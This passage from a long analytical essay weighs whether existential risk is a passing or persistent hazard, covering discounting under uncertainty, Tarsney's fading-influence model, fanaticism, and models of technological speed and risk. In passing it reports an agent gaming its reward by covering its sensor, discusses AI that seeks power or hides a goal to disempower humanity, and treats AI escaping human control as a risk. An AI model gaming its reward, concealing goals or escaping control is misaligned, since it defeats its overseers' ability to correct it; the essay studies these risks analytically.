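| All risks continue | 16.7% | 6v | 0.1v |
| AI risk ends, other risks continue | 7.4% | 13.5v | 0.2v |
| AI risk ends, other risks fall by nine-tenths | 0.74% | 135v | 2.3v |
| AI risk ends, other risks fall to 0.01% | 0.01% | 10,000v | 167v |

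If only AI risk ended, the value of a cut in risk would only about double, because pandemics and other dangers would still be likely to wipe out humanity within a couple of thousand years. Nearly all the value in the last row comes from assuming that AI makes everything else safe.

### How superintelligence could reduce other risks

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, including those from synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology. In a 2022 comment quoted in the online encyclopedia entry *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman gave a longer list of ways that risk could fall. Cheap detectors and barriers could stop biological attacks, and aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI. AI systems could also enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

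Shulman's suggestion about treaties offers an answer to Thorstad's doubt that any institution founded today could affect risk in the distant future. Human institutions change because their members die, lose interest or want something else. Software can be copied exactly, so an AI enforcement system might apply the same rules indefinitely. In Bostrom's more centralised version, a single authority controls civilisation and manages every existential risk.

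If these mechanisms work, the dangerous period could also be short. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that most experts on its panel expect artificial general intelligence before 2100, with a median date of 2050. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform highly skilled professionals, which is a lower standard than the ability to police the whole world. But even if that ability took another century to develop, the dangerous period would last only about two centuries.

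### Why AI might keep risk high

Building one safe AI system doesn't make the next one safe. If developers introduce a fundamentally new generation every decade and each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6% per century and never falls. But if the first generation carries a 10% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, humanity has an 81% chance of surviving all of them. AI is therefore a transition risk only if each success makes later systems much safer, perhaps because aligned systems help to design or control their successors.

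Alignment also doesn't stop people from using AI to harm one another. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe how AI could lead to catastrophe without escaping control, by making war more destructive or speeding up dangerous biology. Rival governments could each have an obedient superintelligence and still fight, or build new weapons because they fear others are doing so.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) also challenges the idea of a single transition, arguing that smaller harms from AI could accumulate and reinforce one another until society can no longer recover. On this view, much of the danger is a state risk, which lasts as long as AI keeps weakening the systems people depend on, so safely building the first superintelligence would not end it.

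Bernard adds that AI could make the world richer without making it safer, or increase the dangers from other technologies. Humanity might also later face an obstacle that nobody has yet identified and that few civilisations survive.

Putting a single government or company in control of superintelligence could avoid conflict, but it could also replace the risk of extinction with another existential risk, permanent bad government. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, MacAskill argues that trying to lock in today's best ideas could make undetected mistakes permanent. He thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single developer. A system that can enforce a weapons ban for a billion years can also enforce a bad law for that long, and models that count only extinction would treat both outcomes as safe.

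### Thorstad's later work on AI

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes a leading argument that AI threatens humanity. According to that argument, power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek power and may disempower humanity.

He objects that an agent with several goals won't always pursue something just because it would be useful. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument also depends on the claim that AI will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is much stronger than the claim that it will seek some power.

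Supporters of the argument point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks more argument is needed to show that they could become catastrophic in systems that understand human values well. As an illustration, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds.

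A chatbot's answer to an imaginary question is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act with real power. A system could also understand morality without being motivated by it. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have reason to hide that goal. His criticism shows a gap in the case for high AI risk, but it doesn't establish that the risk is low.

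If Thorstad is right that AI poses little danger, Ord's total risk estimate falls to about 7.4%, and humanity has no great AI transition to survive. Benign superintelligence could still reduce the other dangers. But in an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad also doubts the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. He acknowledges that other researchers have built models that disagree with him. If superintelligence never arrives, it can't destroy or protect humanity, and any fall in risk has to come from institutions, wealth or space settlement.

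Of these mechanisms, only AI could plausibly cut total risk several hundredfold within a century or two. The case that it would do so depends on several uncertain assumptions, including that people control it well, that it protects them against other dangers, and that this protection lasts.

### What could settle the question

Survival alone will tell us little for a long time. If risk is 20% per century, humanity has an 89% chance of surviving the next 50 years. Someone who thought a persistent 20% risk and no risk at all were equally likely would, after 50 years of survival, raise the probability of no risk only from 50% to 53%. Other observations would be more informative:

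| Area | Would favour a falling hazard | Would favour a persistent hazard |
|---|---|---|
| New AI systems | Serious failures become rarer as systems become more capable | Each generation fails in ways that existing safety methods miss |
| Biology | Detection and vaccines improve faster than tools for making pathogens | Small groups gain the ability to cause pandemics while defences lag |
| Relations between states | Arms agreements survive crises and changes of government | Treaties lapse and rival states race to build new weapons |
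| Later technologies | Researchers find and limit the dangers before anyone can cause a disaster | Dangers become clear only after the technology has spread |

Most of the value in the AI argument comes from AI's effect on other dangers. If AI systems help health agencies stop outbreaks early and help inspectors catch treaty violations, the forecast that existential risk will fall becomes more credible. A long period without AI accidents would be less persuasive evidence for that forecast if engineered pandemics were becoming easier to cause.

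Forecasters' records may also become more useful. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who are good at predicting events five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk.

Telling a fairly safe world from an extremely safe one will be much harder. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years, and at 0.01% it has a 99.9% chance. Surviving that long would therefore be only weak evidence of which risk we face, even though, without pure time preference, the future is worth a hundred times as much at the lower risk.

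## What follows from not knowing the rates

Nobody knows whether existential risk will stay high, and philosophers and economists still disagree about pure time preference, δ. Putting a middle estimate of each rate into the formula for the effective horizon can undervalue survival by a factor of hundreds.

### Averaging weights instead of rates

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman asked how to value a distant benefit when we don't know the right interest rate. The benefit has a different present value at each possible rate, and its expected present value is the average of those values, weighted by the probability of each rate. We should therefore average the discount factors, which convert future benefits into present values, rather than the rates themselves.

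Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 4% a year, and stays the same forever. The average weight after t years is

A(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.04t).

| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 4% | Average weight | Weight at 2.5% | Effective rate in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.55% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.19 | 0.082 | 1.14% |
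| 200 | 0.14 | 0.0003 | 0.068 | 0.0067 | 1.01% |
| 500 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10^−9 | 0.0034 | 0.0000037 | 1.00% |

After 500 years, the average weight is about 900 times the weight we would get by discounting at the average rate.

The effective rate is the speed at which A(t) shrinks. Let r₁ be the lower rate and r₂ the higher one, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Differentiating A(t) gives

R(t) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where w₂/w₁ = (p₂/p₁)e^(−(r₂ − r₁)t), and w₁ + w₂ = 1.

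As t grows, the ratio w₂/w₁ falls to zero, so R(t) falls to r₁. Distant benefits are worth almost nothing at the high rate, so almost all of the average comes from the low rate. A small p₁ delays this fall but can't prevent it. If the 1% rate has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right, the effective rate starts at 3.97% and drops below 1.1% within 300 years.

The proof requires that the possible rates not converge. If high and low rates both drift slowly back to the same average, Weitzman expects his result to hold for centuries but fail over millennia.

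Another method seems just as reasonable and gives the opposite answer. We could calculate what a project's cost would grow to if we invested the money instead. Over 200 years, a pound grows to £7.39 at 1% and £2,981 at 4%, so the project would have to return the average, £1,494. Averaging present values requires only £14.74. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, argue that the conflict disappears when people plan their consumption optimally, and that the long-run rate then declines towards its lowest possible value. Freeman (2010) also sides with Weitzman, proving that the future-value method can reject projects that increase expected well-being.

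Averaging too early causes a similar error when people discount because later generations will be richer. Rendall argues in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy* that this reason for discounting doesn't apply to benefits in scenarios where those generations are poor. Suppose that a century from now, people have a 90% chance of being seven times as rich as today and a 10% chance of being half as rich. If η = 1, an extra pound is worth a seventh as much as today in the first case and twice as much in the second, or 0.33 on average. Using average wealth instead would give 0.16.

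### A small chance that risk will fall

Uncertainty about the hazard rate does not create the conflict between present and future values, because nobody invests money at that rate. Humanity's chance of being alive in a given year is the average of its chances under each hypothesis about the rate, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis.

Suppose the risk this century is 20%. There is a 90% chance that it stays at 20% in every later century, and a 10% chance that it drops to 0.01% per century after this one. Surviving this century is worth v/r, or 5v, in the first case and 10,000v in the second. The expected value is

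0.9 × 5v + 0.1 × 10,000v = 1,004.5v.

More than 99% of that value comes from the unlikely safe case. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, or two percentage points, is therefore worth about 20v. If the risk is certain to persist, as Thorstad assumes, the programme is worth 0.1v. Averaging the possible later risks first would give 18% per century, and the programme would then be worth only 0.11v.

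| Chance that risk falls to 0.01% | Value of a 10% cut this century | Share from the safe case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1v | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.3v | 67% |
| 1% | 2.1v | 95% |
| 10% | 20v | 99.6% |
| 50% | 100v | 99.95% |

Thorstad would have to put the chance of such a fall below about 1 in 2,000 to keep the value below twice his own figure. His doubts about wiser institutions and space settlement don't justify that much confidence. But the timing matters. If there is a 10% chance that risk falls, but only after ten perilous centuries, the cut is worth 2.8v.

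Rendall develops this reply to Thorstad in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024). He finds Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year plausible for a single century. But if it lasted forever, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be less than 1 in 22,000, which he thinks is much too low.

One of his reasons is that some suspected dangers may not exist. If superintelligent AI is impossible, it is impossible in every century, so humanity does not need repeated luck to avoid it. He also thinks a benign superintelligence might remove the other dangers, and that it is reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance to something securing humanity's long-term survival. He cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to think survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely.

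A reader asked why the figure should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50%. Rendall answered that 5% was his subjective judgement, but he felt fairly confident 0.5% was too low. The exact percentage matters less than it may seem, because even at 0.5% the programme in the example is worth 1.1v, eleven times Thorstad's figure.

Rendall also points out that a constant hazard might be much lower than Stern's. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues for 0.01% a year or less. If Stern's 0.1% and Ng's 0.01% are equally credible, humanity has an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Its expected future is 5,500 years, compared with 1,000 on Stern's figure alone.

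Uncertainty about the level of a constant hazard is a weaker reply to Thorstad, because in his Simple Model, reducing risk by a given proportion is worth the same however high the persistent risk is. It does strengthen the case for a programme that removes a known amount of one danger, such as asteroid strikes, when the uncertainty is about all the other dangers.

Uncertainty about population has similar effects. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked other forum users how supporters of existential risk reduction answer Thorstad. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that very large future populations are not extremely unlikely, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no clear group opposes this. If he is right, low birth rates could have little effect on the expected number of future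 people, even if they are the most likely outcome.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post from December 2025, applies this reasoning to lasting safety. It supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible at all, and a 10% chance that people who avoid one catastrophe also survive the others long enough to reach near-zero risk. Together, these probabilities divide the value of prevention by 100, but that value is still enormous if the safe future is large enough.

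One commenter objected that this changes the case for safety work. The original argument required only a dangerous technology and a large future population. The new one also requires a technology that could remove nearly all other risks, and people who doubt that superintelligence will arrive have little reason to accept that. The objection correctly describes what the argument now assumes, but such doubts would have to be very strong to bring the value back to Thorstad's figure.

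### Uncertainty about pure time preference

Weitzman later applied his averaging to pure time preference in a paper on global warming. He found that even an infinitesimal probability that δ is near zero can make the expected harm from warming very large.

The same thing happens with survival. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that δ should be 1% and a 10% chance that it should be zero. If the later hazard is 0.01% a year, the future is worth 99 years of present well-being when δ is 1% and 10,000 years when it is zero. The average is 1,089 years, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the zero rate, which the evaluator thinks has only a 10% chance of being right.

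The average weight is 0.1 + 0.9e^(−0.01t), which is also the weight given by partiality that fades at 1% a year and levels off at a tenth. Someone certain that concern for later people should fade in this way will therefore make the same choices as someone unsure whether it should fade at all.

Averaging over moral views is more contested than averaging over empirical hypotheses. Hypotheses about the hazard all predict how long humanity will last, so we can average their predictions in years. But views about δ differ on how much those years are worth, so averaging them requires a common scale of value, which the views themselves don't provide.

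Imagine that a funder can buy either 2 units of well-being for people alive now or a slightly higher chance of survival. The second option is worth 100 units if δ is zero and about 1 unit if δ is 1%. With the same 90% and 10% probabilities, different rules give different answers:

| Rule | Aid now | Survival | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more likely view | 2 | 1 | Aid |
| Average, giving a unit of present well-being the same value on both views | 2 | 10.9 | Survival |
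| Average, giving the whole future the same total value on both views | 0.018 | 0.010 | Aid |
| Divide the budget according to probability | 90% of the money | 10% of the money | Some of each |

The second rule may seem the most natural, because people who discount and people who don't would agree on the value of curing a headache today. But Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) that if we choose exchange rates that look sensible for small choices, whichever view implies astronomical stakes in the far future will generally "swamp" the others. The third rule prevents this, but it implies that a headache today matters about a hundredth as much if we shouldn't discount as it does if we should.

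δ may also not always be something to be uncertain about. If it measures how impatient a society is, experts who recommend different values may be expressing different preferences, and a government has to find a compromise between them. If δ is a moral truth that people are trying to discover, averaging makes more sense.

Another difference is that survival gives later generations evidence about the hazard but not about whether δ should be zero. In the earlier example, ten centuries of survival after the present one would raise the probability of the safe case from 10% to 51%, and twenty would raise it to 91%. Later generations would use a lower hazard because of this evidence, as the original plan expected, so they would have no reason to reverse the plan. But they might still give the two views about δ probabilities of 90% and 10%, and could then reverse their ancestors' plans, as with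 any other declining rate.

### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Even someone who gives later people full weight and expects a long future may doubt that anything we do now will predictably affect it. Forecasts tend to be less accurate for the more distant future, and Tarsney asks whether the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to influence it declines.

He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he treats as one unit of value. The alternative is work on existential risk, such as research on new pathogens. To focus on the far future, he counts only the benefits of this work that come more than a thousand years from now.

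Some later event may cancel those benefits. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation the grant helped save. If humanity had died out instead, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at a constant rate c per year, the chance that the grant still matters after t more years is e^(−ct), so c works exactly like a discount rate.

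If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the grant is

p × w × ∫ e^(−ct) dt ≈ pw/c.

Here p is the increase in the chance of surviving the first thousand years, and w is the value of each later year. Tarsney sets w at 6 billion years of healthy life, or 600,000 units. For p, he assumes that if everyone on Earth spent a thousand years working only on humanity's survival, they would raise the chance of it by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14. He considers this far too pessimistic, but uses it to test whether the case for safety still holds.

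With these figures, the safety grant does more good than health spending only if

c < 2 × 10^−14 × 600,000 = 0.000000012 a year.

That is about one cancelling event every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could exceed this rate by itself.

The cancellation rate matters more if humanity settles space. In the settlement model that Thorstad criticises, each star supports 300 million people, and the population grows roughly with the cube of time. The benefit of the grant is then roughly proportional to ∫ t³e^(−ct) dt = 6/c⁴, where c is the cancellation rate. A tenfold fall in c can therefore raise the benefit ten thousandfold, compared with only tenfold if humanity stays on Earth.

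| Cancellation rate per year | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value with space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 0.0001% | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.000001% | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity settles space, the safety grant does more good than health spending when the rate is below 0.0135% a year, which is the threshold of 1.34% per century that Thorstad discusses. A persistent risk of 20% per century corresponds to an annual rate about 17 times that threshold, and the grant would then do only about a fifty-thousandth as much good as health spending.

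A safety grant can do more good even if humanity never leaves the Solar System, provided that safety work is more effective than Tarsney assumes. Suppose $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in 10 billion, and larger populations and better lives make life around the Sun a hundred times as valuable as it is today. The safety grant then does more good as long as the cancellation rate is below about 0.6% a year.

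The cancellation rate also depends on what a programme tries to change. A later government can repeal a good law, and another reformer might have passed the same law a few decades later anyway. Tarsney therefore expects the effects of preventing extinction to last longer than those of most efforts to improve institutions or values. But even these effects may not last for billions of years. If the rate is 0.001% a year, 99% of the grant's far-future benefit comes within about a million years.

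Tarsney then assigns probabilities instead of relying on single guesses. He gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives a cancellation rate of 0.0001% a year or less a one-in-a-thousand chance. That combination makes the safety grant worth at least 47 units, because one-millionth of 47 million is 47. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports 10^25 simulated minds, the figure exceeds 150 billion units. As in Weitzman's result, the lowest possible cancellation rates dominate the average, and cubic growth makes their influence much stronger.

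### Should unlikely, enormous futures guide action?

Many people distrust conclusions that depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number. If a stranger promises to create 10^40 happy lives in return for your wallet, even a one-in-10^30 chance that he is telling the truth would give handing it over a higher expected value than any ordinary use of the money. Philosophers call the willingness to follow expected value this far "fanaticism".

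In Tarsney's cautious example, the grant has a 2 × 10^−14 chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. Much of its value also depends on assumptions with a joint probability of one in a million. The chance that the grant makes the difference and these assumptions hold is about one in 50 quintillion. To measure how far a choice depends on such improbable outcomes, he suggests removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and seeing how much must be removed before the preferred option changes. On pessimistic assumptions, removing outcomes with a probability of about 10^−18 could be enough to change it. For someone more optimistic about safety work and space settlement, it might take 10^−8 or more.

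Rendall argues that longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities, because a 5% or 10% chance of lasting safety isn't tiny. It isn't, but a funder also has to multiply it by the chance that the money prevents a catastrophe. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package lowers risk by 0.1 percentage points and lasting safety has a 10% chance, the package has a 1 in 10,000 chance of securing a very long future. Governments routinely act on risks of that size. A $1 million share of the package has about a 1 in 4 billion chance.

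A rule that ignores very small probabilities could therefore imply that a government should buy the whole package but that each of 400,000 donors' shares is worthless, although the donors together would buy the same thing. This is a serious problem for any fixed cut-off, but the objection doesn't help someone who thinks even the whole world's efforts would have only a minuscule chance of success.

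*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* openly accepts fanaticism. It argues that we can ignore large payoffs only if their probability falls at least as fast as their size grows, and that any doubt about this brings the huge expected value back. A commenter replied that the probability often does fall this fast in real offers, since bigger promises are usually less believable. The post also gives some probability to infinite value, which creates a worse problem. Another commenter noted that if one action has some chance of leading to infinite value, so does every other action. All their expected values are then infinite, so the calculation can no longer show that safety is better than bednets.

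Tarsney has proposed rejecting stochastically dominated options, a principle that doesn't require maximising expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Anyone who prefers more value to less should choose the dominant option, however they feel about small probabilities.

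The safety grant can dominate health spending even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing, because nobody knows how much value the world will contain independently of the funder's choice. If that uncertainty is wide enough, a certain gain of 10,000 years of healthy life barely changes the chance of reaching any particular total, and a tiny chance of an enormous gain can change it more. Tarsney thinks the uncertainty is probably wide enough that even people who reject fanaticism must choose the safety grant when its expected value is higher. He doesn't consider this conclusion robust, because other reasonable estimates of the probabilities would leave them free to choose health spending.

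## Does faster technology raise or lower total risk?

Faster progress brings forward both the inventions that endanger humanity and the ones that protect it. Whether it lowers total risk therefore depends on how many dangerous years humanity would otherwise live through, and on whether developing inventions faster makes them more dangerous.

The most detailed analysis is *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth raises risk at first but improves humanity's chance of surviving in the long run. Trammell joined him for the 2024 drafts, which simplify the economics and add transition risk. The December 2025 version addresses which growth rate minimizes total risk.

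### Moving faster along the same path

Suppose the yearly hazard depends only on the world's level of technology, A. Total risk is then the area under the hazard curve, H = ∫ h(A(t)) dt. If technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once, and the faster it moves, the less time it spends there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of years:

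H = ∫ h(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA.

Because the speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator, doubling the speed through any range of technology halves the total hazard from that range, however dangerous that technology is.

In the following example, the world passes through three stages before becoming safe. The last two columns show what happens if it moves twice as fast through the first stage only, or through all three.

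| Stage | Yearly hazard | Years at normal speed | First stage twice as fast | All stages twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present technology | 0.1% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| New dangers | 0.4% | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Better protection | 0.1% | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Total hazard, H | | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.15 |
| Chance of reaching safety | | 74% | 76% | 86% |

Speeding up only the first stage makes the near future look worse. The new dangers arrive 25 years earlier, so the chance of surviving the next 50 years falls from 95% to 88%. But humanity would have to face those dangers anyway, and it spends 25 fewer years exposed to the old ones.

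Pure time preference, δ, can reverse this conclusion. If life is equally good at every stage, someone with δ = 1% values the future at 86.8 years of present well-being at normal speed and 85.4 years with the faster first stage. In this example, anyone with δ above about 0.4% would prefer the slower path, even though it is more likely to end in extinction. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe, concern for the short term can justify slowing technology here.

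If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, but speed can still affect how long humanity lasts. A world that stopped at a technology level with a hazard of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that rushed to a level with a permanent hazard of 0.223% a year would last 448 years. A total utilitarian would prefer to stop in a case like this.

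If safety lies ahead, stopping technological progress forever would keep humanity from reaching it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The risk may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were reset enough times, one of these standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

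The argument also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, dividing the hazard by the square of elapsed time. If dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If acceleration makes it grow with time to the power of 1.5, total risk becomes infinite.

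### The risk Kuznets curve

Growing wealth could lower the hazard, because richer people will pay more for safety. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean up, a pattern economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Existential risk might also rise and then fall as people grow richer.

In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, which preceded the 2020 paper, the hazard is proportional to C^ε ÷ G^β, where C is total consumption and G is total spending on safety goods. If β is larger than ε, growth reduces risk even when society spends a fixed share on safety. If ε is moderately larger than β, risk rises until people become rich enough to shift resources towards safety. If ε is much larger and research quickly becomes harder, nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

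The 2024 model replaces the two kinds of goods with a single level of technology, A, which sets how much people could consume and grows at a rate g. A planner, meaning an idealised government, chooses the share x that people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

h = k × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

At a fixed x, new technology raises the hazard. But because β is larger than α, a society can lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all its extra capacity on safety.

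While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises. Later, the planner cuts consumption until the well-being lost through a further small cut equals the well-being gained through a lower hazard. That point satisfies

C^(1 − η) = β × h × v, or h = C^(1 − η) ÷ (βv),

where C is now actual consumption, v is the planner's discounted value of the future, and η, as before, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If η is above 1, there is a limit to how good a year of life can become, so v levels off while consumption keeps growing. The hazard then falls exponentially, its total is finite, and humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. If η is 1 or less, v keeps rising with consumption and the hazard falls too slowly or not at all.

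The next table applies the paper's formulas with g = 2%, α = 1, β = 2 and a planner who discounts at 2% a year.

| η | Hazard in the long run | Growth of actual consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | 1% |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time, which is too slow | 1% |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | 0.8% |
| 2 | Falls by 0.67% a year | 0.67% |
| 3 | Falls by 1% a year | 0.5% |

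The planner's impatience doesn't determine whether long-run survival is possible. When η is above 1, even a very impatient planner eventually spends enough on safety, because by then the planner is rich and has little else worth buying. But a more impatient planner accepts more danger before that point. With η = 1.5, halving the planner's discount rate eventually lowers the hazard at each level of technology by 43%, while doubling the level of technology lowers it by 13%.

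In this model, faster growth helps in two ways. Society spends less time at each dangerous level, and the prospect of a richer future gives the planner a reason to protect it sooner. Even growth that continues forever can be too slow to give humanity any chance of surviving forever. With the values in the table and η = 1.5, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for that chance to exist.

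Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate the path of risk with η = 1.5, starting from a present hazard of about 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks roughly 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards. A sudden advance equal to ten years of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the values of α and β partly to produce a clear illustration, so the timing of the peak is not a forecast.

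### When the danger comes from each new step

With transition risk, such as the danger of creating an unfamiliar virus or training a more powerful AI, the yearly hazard depends on the speed of progress. Without any policy response, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write it as

h = k × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ, so H = ∫ k × A^α × (dA/dt)^(ζ − 1) dA.

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how much haste matters. At ζ = 1, speed doesn't affect total risk. Ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk leave a 90% chance of survival whether they take ten years or a hundred. If ζ is above 1, haste makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because researchers have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. If ζ is below 1, moving faster lowers total risk.

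In the model, faster technology is safer when a planner responds to risk. Once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(η − 1), which equals 5 with the simulation's values. This result depends on one safety effort covering many experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens protects against every laboratory in the area, so running two experiments together doesn't double the cost of monitoring. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model doesn't fit such cases.

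### The growth rate that minimises risk

The real world has both state risk and transition risk. Suppose a stretch of technological development takes a century at today's speed, and state risk adds 0.1 to the total hazard over that stretch. Suppose also that ζ = 2, so doubling the speed doubles the total transition risk. The table shows the chance of catastrophe over the whole stretch if transition risk adds 0.02 or 0.4 at today's speed.

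| Speed compared with today | Low transition risk | High transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 33% | 39% |
| Half | 19% | 33% |
| The same | 11% | 39% |
| Double | 9% | 57% |
| Four times | 10% | 80% |

The safest speed is about 2.2 times today's if transition risk is low, and half of today's if it is high. More generally, a small acceleration lowers total risk if the state risk exceeds (ζ − 1) times the transition risk.

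In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, transition risk can limit the safest rate, but any state risk keeps it above zero. Without state risk, permanent stagnation would be safest, because humanity would never take the dangerous steps.

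This claim is more guarded than those in the 2024 drafts. The earlier draft said that acceleration "typically decreases the risk" of an eventual catastrophe, and the December 2024 draft limited the claim to acceleration that affects all sectors equally. Finding that the safest growth rate is positive doesn't show that the world should speed up, because present growth may already be above that rate.

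On Ord's estimates, 10% for AI and about 7.4% per century for the other dangers, a small increase in AI risk could cancel the benefit of faster technology. Suppose that superintelligence will arrive in 25 years and end the other dangers if it is safe. Halving the wait to 12.5 years would avoid about one percentage point of other risk, but total risk would still rise if the rush increased AI risk from 10% to more than about 10.9%. If superintelligence were a century away, halving the wait would lower total risk as long as AI risk stayed below about 13.4%. Hurrying therefore reduces other risk by less when the transition is nearer.

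### When to deploy a dangerous but protective technology

A simple rule for such cases, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* credits to Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026), compares the gain in safety from waiting with the danger of waiting. Binder's version concerns the survival of humanity. Let p(t) be the chance that a superintelligent system is safe if people deploy it at time t, and let h be the background hazard until then. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the deployment is

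P(t) = e^(−ht) × p(t).

This reaches its maximum when p′(t)/p(t) = h. People should therefore wait while the chance of safe deployment is growing by a larger proportion each year than the background hazard, and deploy when the two rates are equal. If research lowers the risk of deployment at a steady rate a, they should deploy once that risk has fallen to

h ÷ (h + a).

With a background hazard of 0.223% a year and a deployment risk that falls by 10% a year (a = 0.105), the threshold for deployment is 2.1%. A risk that starts at 20% takes about 21 years to fall to that level. Waiting until then gives a 93% chance of survival, compared with 80% for immediate deployment. Bostrom's threshold for the same rate of research was higher, at 18.6%, because he counts ordinary deaths against waiting.

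The threshold also depends on whose survival the decision-maker cares about. A government that believes it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by a rival would deploy once the risk of doing so fell to 8.7%. Sharing a new safety technique that lowered this risk from 12% to 8% could therefore backfire, because the government might then deploy when humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 2.1%.

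Reducing other dangers makes it safer to delay advanced AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that this could give researchers more time to solve alignment. Under Binder's rule, halving the background hazard lowers the threshold to about 1% and justifies waiting another six and a half years.

The rule treats AI as dangerous only at deployment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also includes a state risk from AI systems already in use, which could escape human control in any given month. 2PM concludes that pausing only increases exposure, because it adds months of this risk without making the remaining steps safer. That is true only if the extra time does not improve safety.

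### Optimal policy and actual policy

The Kuznets curve depends on a planner who responds to danger as soon as doing so is worthwhile. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be far from this, and that acceleration could raise total risk if policy fails severely and for a long time. Their counterexample, in which safety measures follow a fixed timetable, is an extreme case of such a failure. Faster research doesn't automatically speed up legislation or treaty negotiations.

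A late response may also be impossible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world in which people build AI with fixed values before they realise that economic growth is increasing the danger. The AI might then underestimate the risk and never take the necessary measures. Wealth also does little to reduce rivalry. A government that builds dangerous weapons because it fears its neighbour may build more as both countries grow richer.

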